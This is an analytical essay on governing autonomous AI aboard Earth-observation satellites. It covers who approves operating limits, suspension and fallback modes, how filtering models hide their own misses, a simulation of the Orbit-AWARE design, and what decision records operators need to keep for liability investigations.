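The operator should name the person who approves each limit, and that person should not be responsible for sales. Others who bear the risk should also have a say. A fire service should agree to the alert limits, and a customer that owns the images should agree to the rules for deleting them. The licensing authority should see the limits on manoeuvres, because these can put other operators' satellites at risk. The maker should supply the test results but should not approve its own product.

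Suspending the system should be easier than approving it. Any controller on duty should be able to suspend it without asking a manager or proving what went wrong, and only the person who approved the limits should be able to restart it. After the Lion Air crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration estimated that without a fix the 737 MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and a second 737 MAX crashed less than five months after the first. The estimate was reason enough to suspend flights before investigators had fully explained the first accident.

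The satellite also needs to be able to suspend the model without waiting for a controller, who may not reach it for an hour. It could do so when a memory check fails, two sensors give conflicting readings or the budget runs out.

Suspending a model can also be dangerous, so the operator has to choose in advance what replaces it. If a deletion filter is suspended, the satellite can keep every image until its memory fills. Suspending a fire detector leaves a province without warnings, so the operator has to tell the fire service at once. Switching off collision avoidance with nothing in its place could cause a collision. A simpler formula with stricter limits could take over until ground controllers make contact.

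Approval should end on a fixed date, perhaps after each fire season, and earlier after a serious error or any change that requires a new test. Growth in the number of satellites is also a reason to review the limits. Tommaso Sgobba, who heads an international association for space safety, explains in Infobae that doubling the number of satellites in a band of orbits roughly quadruples the number of pairs that could collide. SpaceX has asked for permission to expand to 100,000 satellites, and limits that were reasonable for 10,000 may no longer be suitable at that size.

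If nobody renews an approval, the satellite should fall back to a safer arrangement. A fire detector might return to flagging images for people to examine, as it did in the first stage of its release.

### Cases nobody foresaw

Critics of preset limits can argue that the worst accidents come from situations nobody imagined, so nobody could have written a rule for them. A person might recognise that something is strange, as Petrov did in 1983.

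Operators can set a useful limit without predicting what will cause a failure. A cap of one ten-second burn restricts the damage equally well after a radiation fault, a bad training image or a forged message. The two-sensor rule would have stopped MCAS from acting on a faulty reading whether the fault came from a bird strike or a poor repair. The operator can also program the satellite to choose the most reversible option, such as keeping the image or sending an alert marked as uncertain, when the data fall outside the conditions its tests covered.

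This answer is weaker when doing nothing is also dangerous. If the satellite's tracking data make no sense and another object is approaching, neither moving nor staying is clearly safe. Preset limits can also fail when several satellites follow them at once. Heron and Plover, the satellites in the earlier example, could each have made one small, permitted manoeuvre and still collided. Their operators would have needed a shared rule on which satellite moves, or a way to exchange plans beforehand. Some of the infrastructure for this coordination exists: according to Mediasat, a US government service for coordinating space traffic covered more than 11,345 satellites in August 2026.

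A limit can also block the right action. If a satellite may send only 20 alerts per pass and lightning starts 30 fires, the ten unreported fires could include one that threatens a village. The operator can reduce this risk by having the satellite report the most dangerous fires first. Some risk would remain, but a hurried human reviewer could also choose badly. For a large orbit change, there are usually days to decide, so the satellite should wait for someone on the ground to approve it.

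## What must be recorded to establish what went wrong

An operator that lets a satellite act within preset limits has to check the satellite's behaviour afterwards, which requires a record. If the satellite overwrites every image that its model scores low, the operator has a record of the alerts but not of the events the model missed.

### How a filter hides its own errors

Geng and colleagues, who coined the term "self-blinding loop", describe two ways an unreliable model can keep important images from reaching the ground. In suppression, the model gives them low scores and the satellite compresses, delays or deletes them. In flooding, unimportant images get high scores and use up the downlink. Suppose a satellite can send 60 images a day, and sunlight makes its model score 200 images of greenhouse roofs above 0.9. An image of a smouldering forest that scores 0.85 then stays on board, even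 though the model detected the fire. A test of the model's accuracy can overlook this because it counts correct classifications, not the images that reached the ground.

A feedback loop begins when staff on the ground use the images they receive to check the model and train its next version. If images of peatland fires never arrive, nobody notices that the model missed the fires, and the new version learns no more about peatland than the old one did.

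In Orbit-AWARE, a design proposed by Geng and colleagues, the satellite keeps some images in protected memory regardless of the model's score and reserves a share of the downlink for them. Software also monitors the incoming images, the scores and the mix of images waiting for transmission. A sudden rise in high scores could come from a real disaster or a model error, so an alarm doesn't prove that the model has deteriorated without labelled images or other outside evidence. The satellite still starts keeping more images as soon as there is doubt, because it cannot restore deleted ones.

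Staff on the ground then label the protected images and train a new version. The satellite verifies who sent it and tests it on protected images, giving it either no control over data or restricted control. If the new version performs well enough, it gains full control in stages, and the satellite keeps the old one in case it has to switch back. An onboard AI agent may suggest a diagnosis or request particular images, but its proposals take effect only if fixed rules allow them.

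### What the simulation found

Geng and colleagues tested the design on the ground with xBD, a public collection of satellite images labelled for building damage. They trained a small neural network on images of other disasters and then gave it 577 image tiles from a fire in southern California. Of these, 130 were critical, meaning they showed at least one destroyed or badly damaged building. The downlink budget was 10% of the tiles, or 58.

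| Method | Critical tiles delivered | Utility score |
|---|---|---|
| Original ranking throughout | 32 | 33.10 |
| Fixed share of tiles chosen without the model | 28 | 33.74 |
| Rule-based response to drift | 35 | 44.69 |
| Orbit-AWARE | 40 | 48.38 |
| Ideal selection using the true labels | 54 | 57.47 |

Orbit-AWARE delivered 14.3% more critical tiles than the rule-based alternative, and its utility was 8.3% higher. It responded in the third of 18 time windows, compared with the seventeenth for the rule-based method.

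The 14.3% amounts to five tiles in one simulated deployment. The researchers used the true labels to arrange the tiles so that the model's ranking grew steadily worse, whereas a real failure might be sudden or affect only some types of land. The utility score gives 60% of its weight to delivering critical tiles and 40% to improving the model. The rule-based method did slightly better on improving the model, with 8.5 points against 7.0, and would have scored higher overall if delivery had counted for less than about 30%.

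The readmission test rejected the first new version of the model, which had ranked the delivered tiles worse than the original did. In a separate audit, however, that version scored slightly better than the original, 0.651 against 0.631, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The results probably differ because 33 of the 48 test tiles were critical, compared with fewer than a quarter of all the tiles. The test accepted a later version, which scored 0.696 in the audit, but only after the satellite had used its whole downlink budget. The simulation therefore does not show whether the improved model would have delivered more critical tiles.

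A protected sample can also displace critical tiles. The method that reserved a fixed share for tiles chosen without the model delivered four fewer critical tiles than the original ranking. Such a sample is also unlikely to include a missed fire. In the earlier wildfire example, 100 tiles chosen at random would have about a 0.2% chance of including either of the two misses. The operator can use the sample to detect changes in the landscape or the sensor, but needs an image of the specific place to investigate a particular fire. The satellite should therefore hold every rejected image for a few weeks, so that the operator can request it once someone reports a fire.

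### The minimum record and its size

An investigator needs the following for each tile the model scores, including those that produced no alert:

| Item | Question it helps to answer | Assumed size |
|---|---|---|
| Image tile, or a compressed copy | Was the fire visible? | 150 kB |
| Time and place | Was the satellite observing the farm, and when? | 16 bytes |
| Score | How likely did the model rate a fire? | 2 bytes |
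| Sensor health | Were the data usable? | 4 bytes |
| Threshold and model version | Had the operator approved these settings? | 1 byte, referring to a list of settings |
| Action | Did the satellite send, hold or delete anything? | 1 byte |
| Receipt by the recipient | When did the alert arrive, and when did someone open it? | Stored on the ground |

The 150-kilobyte figure is the average size of the tiles that Orbit-AWARE delivered in the simulation. The list of settings should identify each model version by a checksum of its weights, because two versions can easily end up with the same name. A satellite in low orbit moves about 7.5 kilometres a second, so if the software calculates a fire's location from the time, a clock that is one second wrong puts the fire about 7.5 kilometres from where it is.

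Without the image, the record takes 24 bytes per tile. Suppose the satellite scores 100,000 tiles a day and sends 108 alerts:

| Part of the record | Calculation | Daily size |
|---|---|---|
| Data on every tile | 100,000 × 24 bytes | 2.4 MB |
| Images behind the alerts | 108 × 150 kB | 16.2 MB |
| Random sample of other images | 100 × 150 kB | 15 MB |
| Total sent to the ground | | 33.6 MB |

Suppose also that the satellite has a link of 5 megabits per second. It can then send 187.5 megabytes in a five-minute pass, less than the few hundred megabytes that *Trabant* gives as the low end for observation satellites. The record would take up 18% of one pass, which is about 1% of the daily capacity with 15 passes a day, or 9% with only two.

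The satellite can store two weeks of rejected tiles in only 210 gigabytes of onboard memory and send a requested tile in a quarter of a second. Sending every rejected tile would be impractical, because each day's 15 gigabytes would need 80 passes.

The operator should keep the record for as long as someone could sue. Ten years of records would cover the usual time limit on EU product liability claims and take up about 123 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

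### One missed alert, with and without the record

Suppose a grass fire starts near a farm at 15:40. The satellite passes over at 16:10 and sends no alert. A neighbour phones the fire service at 16:55, and a crew arrives 25 minutes later, when the house is already burning. If the satellite had sent an alert at 16:20, the crew could have arrived by 16:45.

If the operator has kept no record, it can show only where the satellite was and that its list of alerts has no entry for the farm. The maker suggests that the sensor may have failed, and the operator suggests that the model may have missed the fire. In an EU product liability claim, the maker is most at risk of liability, because the court may presume a defect or a causal link and the maker has no evidence to rebut it. If the farmer sues the operator for carelessness, the claim will probably fail for lack of proof, and the farmer will bear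 the loss. The operator may therefore benefit most from its decision to keep no record.

Now suppose the operator has kept the record. The image shows a patch of hot grass, the sensor was working, and the model gave the tile a score of 0.71. The list of settings shows that in June, after a customer complained about false alarms, the operator raised the threshold from the maker's recommended 0.6 to 0.8. The operator has to explain its choice, and the maker can use the record in its defence.

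Other entries would have pointed to other parties:

| What the investigator finds | Who has to explain |
|---|---|
| The fire is obvious in the image, but the score is 0.12 | The maker |
| That part of the image had no usable data, and nobody told the fire service | The operator |
| The satellite sent an alert, but it never arrived | The operator, or the company that ran the link |
| The alert arrived at 16:16, and nobody opened it until 16:58 | The fire service |
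| The image shows no heat at all | Possibly nobody, if the fire was still too small to detect |

Even with a complete record, the operator could argue that 0.8 was a reasonable threshold, and a court would want to know how many false alarms it prevented. But the dispute would be about a decision that someone made, so the common claim that nobody can show fault when a machine decides would be much weaker.

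### Who holds the record

The company best placed to keep the data may also be the one the data shows to be at fault. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that after the fatal Tesla crash in Key Largo in 2019, the car uploaded its data to Tesla's servers within moments and marked its own copy for deletion. Tesla then said for years that it did not have the data. In 2024, a hacker working for the victims' side recovered it from a chip that the police had kept.

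Data recovered from the Tesla showed that the car had detected a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and a pedestrian at about 116 feet, but had planned a path straight through the parked truck. Tesla's lawyer argued that the same data proved the driver had time to react. At 60 miles an hour, a car covers 170 feet in about two seconds. The judge did not find enough evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but she made it pay for their recovery. Nobody can remove a chip from a satellite in orbit, so if the operator's copy is lost, the evidence may be permanently lost too.

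Under Regulation 996/2010 (European Union, 2010), an independent investigator takes control of an aircraft's flight recorders immediately after an accident. The investigator keeps them even if prosecutors start their own inquiry, and everyone involved must take steps to stop recordings from being erased.

Investigators aim to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame. *ICAO provisions on the protection of accident/incident investigation records* (Desjardin, 2020) explains that international aviation rules restrict other uses of the evidence because people may stop talking openly to investigators if what they provide can be used against them. An authority, which may be a court, can still release protected records if the benefit outweighs the likely harm to this and future investigations. Under the EU regulation, it may release only what is strictly necessary.

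The Supreme Court of Canada applied a similar test in *Canada (Transportation Safety Board) v. Carroll-Byrne* (2022). An Air Canada flight had crashed on landing at Halifax in 2015, and passengers sued the airline, the pilots, the aircraft manufacturer and others. The manufacturer asked for the cockpit voice recording to use as evidence, as the maker would in the farmer's case. The accident board, which held the only copy, opposed the request, as did the airline and the pilots. A judge listened to the recording in private and ordered its release, and the Supreme Court upheld the order by seven votes to two.

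In the United States, the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* lets a court release a cockpit voice or video recording only if the parties cannot have a fair trial without it, and the court must then keep it under seal. These limits do not apply to flight data. The Code also bars any use of the accident board's report in a lawsuit for damages over the accident. In England, by contrast, the High Court ruled in *Rogers v Hoyle* (Leggatt, 2013) that a report by the UK's air accident investigators was admissible in a civil case, and the Court of Appeal agreed, according to HFW's *Landmark English Court of Appeal decision upholds admissibility of accident investigation reports* (2014).

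Aviation investigations keep some records secret mainly to protect pilots' privacy and their willingness to speak. Those reasons also apply to an interview with the engineer who raised the threshold, but not to a list of scores and thresholds. After a missed alert, an investigator could therefore keep staff interviews confidential but let the farmer's lawyer see the satellite's data. Access to the data would matter even more if a court could not use the investigator's report, as in the United States.

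These aviation rules do not cover satellites, so no investigator takes custody of the data after a satellite misses a fire. A licensing authority could partly make up for this by requiring the operator to deposit a copy of each day's record with an independent body. Each day's record is 33.6 megabytes, so this would cost little.

Germany's *Satellite Data Security Act*, published in the Bundesgesetzblatt in 2007, requires operators of high-grade observation satellites to record the commands that control the satellite and its sensors, and to keep those records for at least five years. The requirement exists for reasons of national security, and it doesn't mention onboard decisions. If a model turns the camera by itself, the operator could argue that there was no command from the ground to record. A fire-detection satellite with coarse images might fall outside the Act.

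### Bandwidth, trade secrets and security

The figures above suggest that a satellite with a normal downlink would use little of the bandwidth its operator bought for customers' images to send the record, so the operator has little reason to object. A satellite that relies on a relay at 10 kilobits per second would need about seven and a half hours a day to send the full 33.6 megabytes. It could instead send only the data on each tile, which takes just over half an hour, and keep all the images on board until someone asks for them. The record isn't urgent, so the satellite can always send alerts first.

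Makers have a better argument that the record would reveal trade secrets. One image and its score disclose very little about a model, but a competitor with millions of such pairs could train an imitation. The farmer's lawyer needs only the image tiles around the farm, the settings at the time and perhaps results for similar land. A court can restrict who sees even these, as American courts do with cockpit recordings.

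The operator could also keep the record and deposit only a checksum of each day's file. The checksum reveals nothing about the contents, but an investigator can later use it to tell whether anyone has altered the file. The operator could still lose the file, so the licence should also penalise a missing record.

An outsider still has to trust that the satellite recorded the right things. A lawyer's commentary published by Mondaq points out that nobody can inspect hardware in orbit, so checks depend on remote analysis and the operator's statements. It recommends remote attestation, among other measures. Typically, a protected chip signs a checksum of the running software. An investigator could then confirm which model was on board, though not whether the sensor was working properly.

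The security objection is strongest for ship detection. A smuggler who obtained the record could learn which boats the model misses and what threshold it uses, and the stored images may show military sites. Encryption and restricted access reduce the danger, and the operator can delay the release of sensitive images. The risk is smaller for a fire detector, although an arsonist could learn when the satellite passes and how large a fire must be to trigger an alert. Anyone can already calculate the pass times from public tracking data, and a fire service needs to know the smallest fire the satellite can detect.
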